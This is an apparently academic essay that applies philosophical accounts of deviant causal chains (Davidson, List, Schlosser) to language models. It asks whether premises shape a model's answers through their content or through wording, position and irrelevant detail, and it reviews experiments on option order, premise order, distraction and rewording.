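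Shkolnikov uses "deferred commitment" to name the mistake of treating a later report or explanation of a choice as evidence that the choice or the reason was already there. In his example, a user asks a model to pick a secret number between 1 and 10 and reply only "DONE". Some turns later the user asks for the number, and the model says 7. Suppose the software always takes the most probable token until this final reply, which it draws at random. The model is then in the same state before the reply in every run, yet different runs can produce different numbers. So no run can have contained its own secret choice, and the number is first determined when the software picks the token. An explanation that follows an answer can arise similarly, as a plausible reason for a choice already in the text.

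This can also happen in individual replies from a model that does respond to the premise. Model B recommends azithromycin in about 90 of 100 runs when the prompt mentions the allergy, and in about 20 when it doesn't. The premise therefore changed the recommendation in at least 70 of the 90 replies. In up to 20 others, the same random draw would have produced azithromycin without the allergy in the prompt. All 90 replies may cite the allergy, and reading them doesn't show in which ones it changed the recommendation.

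### When the model acted on a bad reason

Othello kills Desdemona for a false reason, but it is still his reason. A model could likewise base its answer on a false or weak consideration without the causal chain being deviant. Model A could be such a case if it is simply misreading. If it takes the sentence about the brother to be about the patient, and overlooks "ruled out" in the sentence about the tests, it wrongly concludes each time that the patient is allergic, which makes azithromycin a sensible answer. Its original answer may then have been based on the allergy all along, and the problem would be poor comprehension.

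We can test for misreading by giving Model A the sentence about the brother and asking whether the patient is allergic to penicillin. If it answers yes, and lists the allergy when we ask for a summary of her history, misreading looks likely. If it answers that only the brother is allergic and still recommends azithromycin, misreading looks unlikely. Shkolnikov's example helps show why this test isn't decisive. The extra question adds tokens to the prompt and so changes the model's state. A correct answer shows that the model can get the fact right when asked, but not that it had the fact right when choosing the drug.

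The misreading theory also doesn't easily explain the ampicillin sentence. To explain why Model A gives azithromycin only 0.24 there, we would have to assume that the model cannot identify ampicillin as a penicillin or cannot identify the signs of an allergy. We can easily check both with direct questions. If the model answers both correctly, the misreading theory needs a separate explanation for the last row, while a reaction to two words explains the whole table.

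Model A might instead be overcautious. Some people might avoid penicillin because a relative is allergic to it, or because a doctor once suspected an allergy strongly enough to order tests. These are poor reasons, but people can act on them. To distinguish an overcautious model from one that reacts to the words "allergic" and "penicillin", we could use a sentence that contains neither word, such as "Ampicillin once gave the patient's mother hives". This should make the overcautious model more likely to recommend azithromycin, since its principle covers relatives, but should not have that effect on the model that reacts to the words.

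### When a premise works by both routes

Many real cases are probably mixed. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that Model C gives azithromycin a probability of 0.90 with the original sentence, 0.20 with the sentence deleted, 0.50 with the allergic brother and 0.60 with the ampicillin reaction. Compared with deleting the sentence, the words alone add 0.30 and the consideration in other words adds 0.40, which together account for the whole difference of 0.70. This sum is rough, because the ampicillin sentence may have effects of its own through words such as "swollen", and because influences on a probability do not have to add up.

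The allergy seems to have been a reason for Model C's answer, since it was enough to make azithromycin the preferred drug without the familiar wording. Model C is similar to the person who hoovers early partly because there will be no time later and partly to annoy the neighbour. But the wording also influenced the answer, and this would do harm in a case where the wording and the facts support different answers.

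Now suppose that Model D's probability of recommending azithromycin is 0.90 with the original sentence, 0.20 without it, and 0.88 with either the brother or the ampicillin reaction. The words alone now add 0.68, and so does the consideration alone, although deleting the sentence takes away only 0.70. Either route produces nearly the full effect, so the original answer would hardly change if we could switch off one and leave the other running. *Sensitive and Insensitive Causation* links causal claims to counterfactuals in simple cases, with no overdetermination and no back-up causes that would act if the actual cause did not. Model D is not a simple case, because either route is nearly enough by itself. Deleting the whole sentence removes both routes at once, so the large effect doesn't show which one mattered. The answer may well have been based on the allergy, but Model D would also recommend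 azithromycin to a patient whose brother is the allergic one.

### List's condition for causal control

The philosopher Christian List has proposed a stricter test than deletion. In *Can AI systems have free will?*, List (2025) argues that something has free will if it is an intentional agent, has alternative possibilities to choose from, and has causal control over its actions. Intentional agents act towards goals on the basis of states such as beliefs and desires. Causal control requires those states to be "difference-making" causes of the actions, which means that the person would not perform the action without the mental state, and with it would also perform the action in other similar circumstances. For example, List's intention to vote yes in a committee controls the raising of his arm, because he would not raise it without that intention and would raise it with that intention on similar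 occasions too.

The idea comes from earlier work on causation. *Non-Reductive Physicalism and the Limits of the Exclusion Principle* (List and Menzies, 2009) used it to defend the claim that mental states can be causes even though physical states realise them. On David Lewis's standard theory of counterfactuals, "if he had the wish, he would lose his grip" is automatically true when he does have the wish and does lose his grip, because no situation resembles the actual one more than the actual one itself. List and Menzies reject this rule and require the statement to hold in a range of relevantly similar situations, including ones that did not happen.

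This condition helps with Davidson's original climber, whose slip may have been bad luck. If the same wish would have left his grip firm on a slightly different day, the wish was not a difference-making cause, and he did not have causal control. But under the same condition, a murderer with poor resolve, who wants to be rid of the weight and deliberately lets go only half the times he has that wish, also lacks causal control.

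It does worse with a climber who loses his grip every time he has the wish and never otherwise. Without the wish he would hold on, and with it he would let go in any similar circumstances, so he satisfies both counterfactuals as well as List's committee member does. Yet he still loses his grip involuntarily, out of nervousness. List observes that giving people information and motives is usually a better way to influence them than acting directly on their brains. That is true here too, since an enemy of the man on the rope could make the climber lose his grip just by reminding him how heavy his partner is and how easily he could let go.

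Barry treats making a difference and having control as separate requirements for acting intentionally. In a story he takes from David Velleman, a man meets an old friend to settle a small disagreement. The friend's remarks provoke him into sharper and sharper replies, and they part in anger. The man later realises that his grievances had already led him to decide to end the friendship, and that this decision made his replies sharp. The decision made a difference to what he did, but Barry is tempted to say that he had lost control of himself. The control Barry has in mind requires an intention that guides the behaviour, not just one that starts it.

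List could reply that the climber's wish is too specific to be the difference-making cause. List and Menzies give the example of a drug that cures patients at any regular dose of 150 milligrams or more. If a patient takes exactly 150 milligrams and recovers, the difference-making cause is that she took at least 150 milligrams, not that she took exactly 150, because 200 would also have cured her. Similarly, McDonnell says of Davidson's climber that any other source of the same nervousness would have had the same effect. If the sight of a falling rock would also have loosened the climber's grip, he might have let go without the wish, so the wish was not the difference-making cause.

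This reply depends on which circumstances count as similar. In their example of a pigeon that pecks at red things, List and Menzies suggest holding its training and the setting fixed and excluding confounding influences. A falling rock seems to be one. If we still count circumstances with a falling rock as similar, we should vary the murderer's circumstances too. Perhaps he would also have let go for an inheritance, in which case his wish to be rid of the weight was not the difference-making cause of his act either. The reply also fails if we imagine a climber whom only this wish would unnerve.

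List's best reply is that he takes causal control to be sufficient only together with his other two conditions. He also says that when we explain behaviour by someone's intentions, we assume that they have several options, evaluate them in the light of their goals, and choose one on that basis. The climber never chose to let go. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls such a slip "mere behavior", no different from the effect of a muscle twitch or a gust of wind. List contrasts actions with reflexes and digestion, and he could class the slip with the reflexes. His causal control condition would then not apply to it, since that condition concerns control over actions.

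The reply protects List's account of free will, because that account is about an agent's capacities and the climber normally has them. But the difficulty is now in explaining the words "on that basis". The climber had the option of letting go and evaluated it, at least far enough to be horrified, but he did not let go on the basis of that evaluation. Davidson gave up on explaining what this means.

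List is still some help, because he treats this as a question about explanation. He would credit a system with choices only if that explained its behaviour clearly better than a description without them. We could say that a thermostat "chooses" to turn on the heating because it "believes" the room is too cold, but the mechanical description works just as well and is simpler. The climber's wish explains the nerves and the nerves explain the slip, so adding a choice would explain nothing more.

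Model A fails by this standard, since a rule about two words predicts its answer in every row. It also fails List's counterfactuals, as long as it is not misreading. When the prompt says that the brother is allergic, the model has no belief that the patient is allergic, and it recommends azithromycin all the same. So a belief that the patient is allergic cannot be the difference-making cause. (List and Menzies deal only with deterministic causes, so for a model that answers by a random draw we have to apply the condition to the answer it favours, not to the one that a particular draw happens to produce.)

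The version of Model B that reacts with alarm and favours the last option is harder to detect. It satisfies List's counterfactuals if the drugs always come in the same order, but not if similar circumstances include the reverse order, which seems as small a change as any. If the alarm instead favoured the word "azithromycin", because the model's training text so often mentions that drug after a warning, changing the order would make no difference. The model would then satisfy the counterfactuals as fully as the climber who always loses his grip. We could still detect the problem by keeping the allergy in the prompt and asking which of the two drugs the patient must avoid. The allergy would then be a reason to answer "amoxicillin", but the alarm would still produce "azithromycin".

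## Measured effects of position, wording and irrelevant detail

Model A and Model B are hypothetical, but researchers have run similar tests on real models. They change the form of a prompt without changing the support for each answer, then count how many answers change. A model that responded only to what the premises support would change none of its answers, except through random token sampling.

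Most of the experiments below show only that a surface feature, such as the position of a sentence, can make a model more likely to give a particular answer. They do not show whether a premise can trigger this effect, as it would in a deviant chain.

### The order of the answer options

Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2023), in *Large Language Models Sensitivity to The Order of Options in Multiple-Choice Questions*, tested GPT-4 and the older InstructGPT, both OpenAI models, on five standard sets of test questions. For each question, they looked for the orders of options that most helped and most hurt the model. On puzzles about putting objects in sequence, GPT-4 scored 92.3% with the usual order, 97.3% with the most helpful orders and 84.2% with the most harmful. The gap between the last two scores, about 13 percentage points, was the smallest they found. The largest was InstructGPT's gap of about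 74 points on the same puzzles.

These gaps are wider than anyone would see in practice, because the experimenters knew the right answers and chose the option orders to produce them. A model that guessed at random each time would also show a wide gap. Pezeshkpour and Hruschka suggested, more specifically, that position determines the answer when a model is undecided between two or three options. One question whose answer changed with the order asked what most items in shops are even when they are on sale, and the leading options were "overpriced" and "expensive". They also asked the models whether more than one option could be a highly probable answer, and the models answered yes for over 94% of the questions whose answers had changed. That figure would be more informative alongside the rate for questions whose answers had not changed.

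Three years later, Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, put the right answer at A for every question, then at B, C and D, and compared the four scores. They did not pick the order separately for each question. They used about 14,000 English questions from the general-knowledge benchmark MMLU, and 1,425 questions in each of four other languages. The table gives the difference, in percentage points, between each model's best and worst positions. The numbers in the Qwen models' names are their sizes in billions of parameters.

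| Model | English, immediate answer | English, step by step | Chinese, step by step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 15.3 | 5.1 | 19.5 |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.8 | 2.9 | 2.6 |
| Qwen3-235B | 12.1 | 2.7 | 3.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1.6 | 3.4 | 7.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 8.1 | 1.5 | 2.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.6 | 3.6 | 20.8 |

Li and colleagues conclude that larger models have less position bias. The table supports this only loosely, since Qwen3-235B did worse than Qwen3-32B when it answered immediately, and GPT-5.2 had a gap of 20.8 points in Chinese. Reasoning before answering helped more consistently, at least in English. DeepSeek-V3.2 also had a smaller gap in its "thinking" mode, where it writes out long reasoning first. Li and colleagues call models of this kind nearly immune to position bias.

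Other text in the prompt can also change which position a model favours. When Li and colleagues put five solved examples before each question and asked for an immediate answer, the gap rose from 15.3 to 56.9 points for Qwen3-1.7B and from 1.6 to 10.1 for DeepSeek-V3.2. They suspect that the correct answers in the examples were unevenly spread over the letters. Of the results in these experiments, this one comes closest to showing that something in a prompt can trigger a positional preference, but the examples did not bear on the question being asked.

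Reasoning models did better still on the LSAT, the admission test for American law schools. Ku (2026), in *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, shuffled the options of 1,037 questions for eight such models and found no significant change in accuracy for any of them. GPT-5's accuracy went from 98.8% to 98.7%, and only five of its answers changed between right and wrong. Two small models switched between right and wrong on 25 to 30% of the questions, but they gained about as many correct answers as they lost.

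Ku infers that the small models' changes were random and not due to position. Equal gains and losses alone don't show this, because a model that favoured some letter would also gain about as often as it lost under a random shuffle. But Ku found no significant preference for any letter. One of the small models also gave the same answer all five times for only 35% of the questions when Ku repeated them without reshuffling. Random sampling of tokens could therefore account for most or all of the changes.

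GPT-5 may have been stable partly because it found the questions easy. *Bits or permutations?* (2026) reports an experiment in which Tamba tried every order of the options on four models, and could detect position bias only when a model got roughly 60 to 95% of the questions right. A model that gets nearly every question right has few close calls in which position could change its answer. The strongest models may still show some bias on harder material. In *Selecting or Solving?* (2026), which used questions about videos, only the weaker models leaned towards early options, but even the strongest chose the last option too rarely. The favoured position also varies between models, as in *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026), where models grading texts on a five-point scale favoured different places in the list of scores.

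We cannot tell from an average over many questions how a model reached any one answer. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (2026) gets closer by examining how Phi-3-mini, a small Microsoft model, answered a single question. The question asks what type of energy a radiator gives off, with the options heat, light, solar and electrical. The model chose A in all four rotations of the options, so it was right only when "heat" was option A. In the other three orders, "heat" received 0.44, 0.44 and 0.32 of the probability, and the option at A received the rest.

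Both content and position therefore affected the model's answer. In the original order they favored the same option, so a reader who saw only that order would have credited the model with knowing about radiators. That may be correct, since "heat" was the only option that drew any probability away from position A. Like the invented Model D, Phi-3-mini may have had a good basis for its answer and a second influence that would have produced the same answer without that basis.

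*Consider, Then Choose* (2026) had models choose among twenty options. When the models judged each option alone, they gave serious probability to about three. Rearranging only the options they had ruled out, with the serious candidates kept in place, changed 15.3% of Qwen3-8B's answers and 6.0% of those of Google's Gemma 4 12B. A complete shuffle changed 17.8% and 11.0%. A preference for certain letters cannot explain the effect of the partial rearrangement, because the serious candidates kept their letters. The position of a ruled-out option is also no reason to prefer one serious candidate over another.

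These results support the last step of the chain imagined for Model B, in which alarm at the patient's allergy favours whichever drug is listed last. They do not show the earlier step, from the premise to that preference, because the studies of option order varied the order and left the premises unchanged. In addition, a model that replies with a single letter cites no premise. Testing for the earlier step would require deleting the premise under each order of the options. Position carries the premise's effect if the premise raises the probability of whichever option comes last, but not if it adds the same amount to an option's probability wherever that option is listed.

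### The order of the premises

The order of the premises in a deduction makes no difference to what follows from them. In *Premise Order Matters in Reasoning with Large Language Models*, Chen, Chi and colleagues (2024) wrote deductions in nonsense words, with facts such as "Alice is duve" and rules such as "If fum, then wozz". The conclusion always followed, and the model had to prove it without a mistake. They compared a "forward" order, in which the rules appeared in the sequence the proof uses them, with the reverse order and several degrees of shuffling.

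On problems with twelve rules to apply, OpenAI's GPT-4-turbo gave valid proofs for 96.5% in the forward order and for between 76.0% and 84.5% in the other orders. Google's PaLM 2-L fell from 88.0% to 57.5% when the order was reversed. The models tended to apply the rules in the order they appeared in the prompt. When the next rule did not apply yet, they often made up a fact that let them use it.

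This study did record what the models cited, because the prompt asked them to say at each step whether they were using a fact or a rule. In a successful proof, the model cites rules that support its conclusion. The proof might have failed had the same rules come in another order, but that doesn't make the chain deviant. Suppose a juror believes the defendant is innocent because of an alibi, which she heard only because she sat close to the witness. Her seat helps to explain her belief, but the alibi is still her reason for it. Likewise, a convenient order may help a model find the rule it needs, and the model then uses that rule because of its content.

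Chen and colleagues also reordered the sentences in 220 arithmetic word problems, and GPT-4-turbo's score fell from 94.1% to 85.0%. They had searched for orders that made a model fail, so the drop is probably larger than it would be for random orders. In one problem, Thomas withdraws $1,000 in twenty-dollar bills, loses ten bills on the way home, spends half of the rest, triples his money and changes it all into five-dollar bills. The correct answer is 240 bills. When the sentence about the loss was moved near the end, all four models answered incorrectly. In one reply, the model subtracted ten five-dollar bills at the end and got 290.

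The model cited the loss in that reply, and the loss changed its answer. But misreading explains this better than a deviant chain does. People normally tell a story in the order in which things happened, so the sentence's position was some evidence, though misleading, about when Thomas lost the bills. The model seems to have misread the sentence and reasoned from that reading.

Later studies give a mixed picture of whether the effect has shrunk. Jiang and Zhai (2026), in *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, described lines of up to 1,024 people, one neighbouring pair at a time, and asked whether the person at one end stood in front of the person at the other. Shuffling the sentences and the list of names changed the accuracy of the GPT models by at most 1.4 points. This is weak evidence of improvement since 2024, because Jiang and Zhai's original prompts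 were already in random order. They compared one shuffle with another, which should give similar averages even for a model that is very sensitive to order, whereas Chen and colleagues compared a shuffle with the order of the proof.

Other recent tests still find that order matters. Alibaba's reasoning model QwQ-32B solved 42.5% of the family-relation puzzles in *RiddleBench* (2025), but 35.8% when the sentences were shuffled. Its score on seating puzzles fell from 17.7% to 14.0%. In *Evaluating Robustness of Reasoning Models on Parameterized Logical Problems* (2026), the order of the conditions significantly affected results on every type of problem. Shuffling improved the results for one type, apparently because the original order had grouped the conditions in a misleading way.

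The direction of the effect also differs between models, as it does for answer options. *Generics and Default Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) tested arguments that combine a general claim (birds fly) with a specific one (Tweety is a bird). On one type of argument, putting the specific claim first raised Code Llama 13B's score from 0% to about 80% but lowered GPT-4 Turbo's. *Theory-Grounded Evaluation of Human-Like Fallacy Patterns in LLM Reasoning* (2025) found that reversing the premises made most of the models significantly less likely to commit certain fallacies. People show a similar effect, and we don't conclude from it that they aren't reasoning from the premises.

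A model might also represent the order of its premises without that order affecting its answer. Tao (2026), in *Order-Invariant Answers, Order-Sensitive Representations in Mathematical Reasoning*, gave sixteen small models lists of rules such as F(3) = 7 and G(7) = −2, each in fifty different orders, and asked for G(F(3)). Tao then measured how clearly the models' internal states separated one order from another. The more accurate models separated the orders more clearly, with a rank correlation of 0.86 on one set of problems and 0.62 on a set with longer chains of rules. After controlling for the models' size, the second correlation could be due to chance. Tao does not claim that representing the order makes models more accurate. But the result suggests that finding a trace of a surface feature inside a model is not enough to conclude that the feature produced the answer.

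### A fact's place in a long prompt

A model may also overlook a fact because of where it appears in the prompt. In 2024, Liu and colleagues reported that models used a relevant document less well when it was in the middle of a long prompt, an effect they called "Lost in the Middle". Li and colleagues repeated this test with twenty documents, placing the only one that contained the answer in five different positions. In English, the gap between the best and worst positions was 6.8 points for Qwen3-1.7B, but only 2.1 points for GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek-V3.2. With 500 questions per language, 2.1 points is about ten questions, a difference that could be chance. The larger models varied more in Arabic, where DeepSeek-V4 had a gap of 6.2 points.

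This experiment shows that a premise's position can determine whether it affects the answer, but not that the effect, when there is one, bypasses the premise's content. Showing that would require evidence that a document in a favourable position influences the answer whatever it says.

### Familiar conclusions and familiar words

A model could also judge an argument by its words. *Sources of Hallucination by Large Language Models on Inference Tasks* (McKenna et al., 2023) describes two biases in how models decide whether a conclusion follows from a premise. Attestation bias is a tendency to rely on what the model remembers about a statement from training. A model with this bias might agree that "Paris is in France" follows from "Paris is beautiful" because it has often met the conclusion. The other is relative frequency bias. Rarer words tend to be more specific, so "she sprinted" implies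 "she ran" but not the reverse, and a model could often answer correctly just by checking whether the conclusion uses the more common word. McKenna and colleagues sorted their questions by whether each bias would give the right answer, and found large differences in behaviour between the groups across three families of models.

Only one of these biases could give rise to a deviant chain. A model that accepts "Paris is in France" because it is familiar would accept it after any premise or none, so the premise has no effect on the answer even if the model cites it. But a model that compares word frequencies does respond to the premise. Given "she sprinted", it agrees that she ran, and given a more common verb, it might not. The premise supports the conclusion and affects the answer, but the effect comes from how often people use the word "sprint", which makes this a complete deviant chain.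 We cannot tell from the comparison of groups which of a model's correct answers came about in this way.

*Explicit Inductive Inference using Large Language Models* (2024) compares attestation bias to an earlier problem, in which older systems could judge many inferences from the conclusion alone because of accidental regularities in their training data. *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026) tests for a similar problem in legal questions. Three models chose among the options of 400 questions without seeing the questions, while the correct option moved through all four positions. Their average scores were almost the same as with the printed order, so any success came from the wording of the options rather than their position. When a model that can pick the correct option this way sees the whole question, it may still cite a fact from the case that contributed nothing to its answer.

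Newer experiments on wording mostly keep the logic of a problem fixed and change its vocabulary. When Jiang and Zhai replaced "in front of" and "behind" with "left" and "right" in the same problems, GPT-4.1's accuracy fell from 93.1% to 70.9%, while Qwen3.5-27B's rose from 81.4% to 86.2%. GPT-4.1 answered "yes" to 78% of the left/right questions, although "yes" was right for only half of them. Rewriting sentences such as "Amy is in front of Bob" as "Bob is behind Amy" lowered GPT-4.1's accuracy by 9.1 points beyond any effect of shuffling, and lowered GPT-5's, at its lowest reasoning setting, by 11.2.

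Averages can hide changes of this kind. Let R be the share of problems that a model gets right in both wordings, W the share it gets wrong in both, and U the share it gets right in only one. Then

R + W + U = 1, and the average accuracy is R + U/2.

GPT-5-mini scored 70.0% on the original wording and 72.0% on the rewritten one, but it answered both versions correctly in only 54.6% of the problems (R) and just one version correctly in 32.9% (U). Some of these changes must come from random draws, as with Ku's small models. In the rest, rewording the same facts changed the answer.

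Familiar vocabulary seems to affect some models less. In *Do LLMs Share Human-Like Biases?*, Dettki, Wu and Rehder (2026) gave more than twenty models stories about two causes of a single effect and asked how likely one event was, given others. They then replaced the names of the events with random strings of characters. Because the questions had no single correct answer, they checked whether each model's pattern of judgements stayed the same. Gemini 2.5 Pro's judgements hardly changed. Those of the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite changed more, but much less when it reasoned step by step.

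An example in *Llama See, Llama Do* (2025) shows how a sentence can improve an answer without supporting it. Asked to complete "In Argentina, people speak the language of", Meta's Llama-3.1-8B favoured words like "love" and "football". When the sentence "In Russia, the primary language is Russian" was added in front, it favoured "Spanish". The added sentence presumably showed the model what kind of completion to give, so it helps to explain the answer, but it is not evidence that Argentinians speak Spanish. Readers would easily notice the problem if a model cited this sentence as its reason. They would be much less likely to notice it if the sentence had been about Argentina's neighbours, most of which do speak Spanish.

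### Sentences that bear on nothing

An irrelevant premise can also change a model's answer. In *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context*, Shi, Chen and colleagues (2023) added irrelevant information to arithmetic word problems, and the models' accuracy dropped sharply. Telling the model to ignore irrelevant information improved accuracy, as did taking the most common of several solutions. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2024) reported that adding a single irrelevant clause reduced accuracy by up to 65%, and concluded that the models were matching patterns rather than genuinely reasoning.

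A standard problem for such tests is about Janet, whose ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats three, bakes with four and sells the rest at $2 each, which makes $18. If a test adds the irrelevant detail that two of the eggs are small, a model that subtracts those two will answer $14.

In *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility*, Qu and Gomes (2026) looked for the source of such mistakes inside Meta's Llama-3.3-70B. Because an extra sentence also lengthens the prompt and adds numbers to it, they wrote a second set of problems for comparison, with neutral sentences of the same length and with the same numbers. They copied internal states from one run of the model into another to find the layers that determine which calculations it performs. They traced the failures to these layers, and mainly to a set of attention heads within them, which are components that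 carry information from one token to another. Some of these heads pushed the model towards the wrong plan, and others pushed against it. Strengthening the second group corrected about half of the failures, but disabling either group ruined the model's performance on problems it normally solved.

This is better evidence about the route than a drop in accuracy, because changing part of the route changed the answers. The irrelevant sentence seems to act by altering the model's plan for the calculation, which could happen in two ways. The model may wrongly take the size of the eggs to matter for the sale, in which case it has a bad reason, as Othello had. Or words such as "small" and "fewer" may trigger subtraction through associations learned in training, whatever the sentence means. Knowing which heads are responsible doesn't settle which explanation is right. Neither would be a deviant chain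 in the full sense, because a sentence about small eggs doesn't justify any answer. But the experiments show how much a sentence can change an answer without giving any reason for it, and a relevant sentence may also have effects of this kind.

Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?*, found that irrelevant sentences affected models' calculations as well as their choice of steps. They generated arithmetic problems from diagrams of which quantities depend on which, so that they could tell a wrong choice of steps from a wrong calculation. Choosing the wrong steps can be a case of acting on a bad reason, but nobody has a reason to make an arithmetic slip. A sentence that causes a slip without entering into the calculation is closer to the climber's nerves, which made him lose control of his hands without changing his mind.

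Irrelevant sentences still distract models, though how much depends on the model and the sentence. When *DAGGER* (2026) added such sentences to math problems, the accuracy of the small Qwen 2.5 (3B) fell from 53.7% to 13.0% on one benchmark, even with worked examples in the prompt. Sentences that gave quantities for a related person or thing did the most damage, much like the detail about the allergic brother in the Model A example. Reasoning models did much better, but their accuracy still fell by 14.2 to 19.9 points, and they used about five times as many tokens.

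An irrelevant sentence does not always lower a model's score. A single red herring lowered QwQ-32B's score on the seating puzzles in *RiddleBench* by 3.1 points but raised its score on family relations by 2.7. When Jiang and Zhai added people who had nothing to do with the line, 14.8% of GPT-5-mini's answers went from right to wrong and 14.6% from wrong to right. These changes almost cancel out in the average score, which therefore hides the distraction.

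### How far reasoning protects a model

Jiang and Zhai also varied how much OpenAI's GPT-5.4 could reason before it answered. Without reasoning, it scored 77.1% on the original wording of the front/behind problems and 82.6% on the rewritten version. At the highest reasoning setting, it scored 99.9% and 99.4%, and its answers to the two versions agreed 99.4% of the time. At that setting, a deviant chain through wording or order could account for very few of its answers to these problems.

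The protection weakened on longer problems. With 2,048 people in the line and the highest setting, GPT-5.4 still scored 94.0% on the original wording but 65.0% on the rewritten one. Jiang and Zhai had also changed how they presented these problems, so length may not be the only cause. Even so, the model's two answers disagreed in about a third of the pairs, although both versions gave it the same facts and it wrote about 15,000 tokens or more of reasoning on each.

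## Whether the premise acts through its content

When GPT-5.4 gives different answers to two wordings of the same long problem, the facts in the problem cannot explain the difference. This kind of contrast is central to Schlosser's account of deviant chains, which holds that a state of mind is an agent's reason for an act only if it causes and explains the act in virtue of its content, meaning what the person believes or wishes for.

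### Schlosser's condition and Tännsjö's objections

Schlosser proposed the condition in 2007 for basic actions, which people perform without having to do something else first, such as opening a hand. The climber wishes to be rid of the weight and the danger. The content of that wish makes it intelligible that he would loosen his hold, and the wish does cause him to loosen it. But Schlosser denies that it does so in virtue of its content, because it works through a nervousness that undermines the climber's control. By contrast, a murderer on the same rope opens his hands because he wants to be rid of the weight and opening them will do it.

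To be intentional, a non-basic action only has to match the agent's intention. The gunman who sets off the stampede pulls the trigger because of what he intends, so he pulls it intentionally. But the death does not happen as he planned, so he does not kill intentionally.

In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Agency*, Schlosser traces the condition to a more general idea, that a cause works in a non-deviant way when the right kind of disposition manifests itself. A glass vase that shatters when someone drops it manifests its fragility. If its fragility instead makes the owner so anxious that he knocks it into a furnace, where it melts, the fragility helps to destroy the vase without manifesting itself.

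Nerve signals and muscle contractions have no content, but Schlosser exempts them from his condition because they belong to a lower level of explanation than everyday talk of intentions and nervousness. Torbjörn Tännsjö objected in 2009 that this misses the point, because even our everyday picture of action includes movements that don't respond to what the agent wants. When he kicks a ball, his legs make many movements that his wish to kick it doesn't specify. Schlosser replies that these movements are parts of the kick, and a part of an action cannot be its cause. On his view, the intention has to cause the whole kick in virtue of its content, while what he calls a motor programme guides the details unconsciously. A counterexample would be an ordinary action whose cause worked through a contentless intermediary at the everyday level.

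Suppose a timid man decides to shout at a thief. The decision makes his heart race, and the excitement gives him the courage to shout. He seems to shout for a reason, even though the excitement helped cause the shout. Schlosser could say that the decision produced the shout directly and that the excitement only removed an obstacle. That is plausible, but it requires us to separate two influences that acted together. We face the same difficulty with a model that responds to both the wording of a premise and the facts.

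Tännsjö also doubted that we need a general criterion. He thought that each type of act has its own standard for the right kind of causal chain. A climber must control the movements of his hands, someone kicking a ball needs less control over his legs, and a professional curving a free kick falls under another standard again. Schlosser attributes these differences to skill. The professional's intention causes adjustments in her kick that a plain intention to kick the ball would not have caused, and this is enough for the intention to work through its content, even if the ball often goes straight. He adds that Tännsjö never says what the separate standards are. Schlosser's argument is stronger, but he leaves "in virtue of content" less clear than a test for language models would need.

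### What the condition could mean for a prompt

A premise can affect a model's answer only through its tokens, so we have to compare many prompts to tell whether it acts through its content. It does if the answer stays the same when the wording changes but the meaning does not, and changes when a small edit to the wording alters the meaning. Similarly, a bilingual juror should reach the same verdict whether they read an alibi in French or English, but might well reach a different one if a "not" were added.

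*Language-Guided Invariance Probing of Vision-Language Models* (2025) puts both halves of this pattern into numbers for systems that score how well a caption fits an image. The same measures work for answers if we replace the score with the probability of the answer. Let x be the prompt, x_r a rewording of it, and x_m a version with a small change that removes the premise's support for the answer a. Then

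invariance error = average over rewordings of |P(a | x) − P(a | x_r)|

sensitivity = average over changes of meaning of [P(a | x) − P(a | x_m)]

Suppose the answer has a probability of 0.90, two rewordings give 0.85 and 0.95, and two changes of meaning give 0.30 and 0.20. The invariance error is then 0.05 and the sensitivity is 0.65. The invariance error uses absolute differences because otherwise the rise and the fall would cancel out and the model would appear unaffected by rewording. Sensitivity uses signed differences because a change of meaning should lower the probability.

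Someone has to decide beforehand which changes should affect the answer. *Position* (2026), which argues for training models to be consistent with themselves, lists a prompt's phrasing, its length and irrelevant facts about the user among the things that should not. But it also grants that much of models' usefulness comes from working out who the user is and responding accordingly, so only some questions call for the same answer to everyone. Even the wording of a premise can matter, if the question is whether the sentence is polite. Tännsjö's idea that standards vary with the type of act has some merit here.

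The two tests have four possible outcomes.

| Rewording, same meaning | New meaning, nearly the same wording | What the outcome suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Answer stays | Answer changes | The premise acts through its content |
| Answer changes | Answer stays | The premise acts through its wording |
| Answer stays | Answer stays | The premise has no effect, or acts through something that all the versions share |
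| Answer changes | Answer changes | Wording and content both matter, or the model is unstable |

When the answer stays the same across all versions of the premise, deleting the premise helps show whether it had any effect. If the answer still doesn't change, the premise probably did nothing, unless another premise made up for its absence. If the answer does change, the model is responding to something that every version kept, such as a shared keyword or the general subject.

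If the answer changes both when the premise is reworded and when its meaning changes, the model may be following the meaning but sometimes thrown off by an unusual phrase, or it may be reacting to any disturbance. In the first case, the answer should move much further, and in the right direction, when the meaning changes. Only an answer that passes both tests meets the proposed reading of Schlosser's condition. Even then, an elaborate pattern of words could produce the same results, as with Model B and the allergic patient.

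### Rewording the question

Very small edits to a question can change a model's answer. *perturber* (2026) gives examples from ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice school science questions. The edits include a doubled space, a typo and a word replaced by one that people easily confuse with it. The answer options stayed the same, and a separate model judged that each edited question meant the same as the original. Yet the tested models went from ranking the right option highest to ranking a wrong one highest. The method compares probabilities and does not sample an answer, so random sampling cannot explain the changes. The examples were all chosen because the answer flipped, so they do not show how often this happens.

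*Fragile Reasoning* (2026) reports how often rewording a problem flipped the answers of three small open models of seven or eight billion parameters, using 677 pairs of problems. Changing the format of the numbers disrupted all three models more than the other kind of rewording did. Mistral-7B was the most sensitive, with 63.1% of its answers flipping when the number format changed and 27.3% with the other rewording. The models always took the most probable token, so the flips did not come from random sampling.

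The same experimenters applied the "logit lens", which treats the state at an intermediate layer as if it were the last and reads off the token the model would then favour. When the two wordings of a problem led to different answers, the readings diverged significantly earlier than in other pairs. In Mistral-7B, which has 32 layers, the divergence for these problems came at about layer 9 on average. Perhaps these models never arrive at a common representation of the two wordings. But an early divergence may only reflect a more disruptive edit, so we cannot tell from the timing what made the answers differ.

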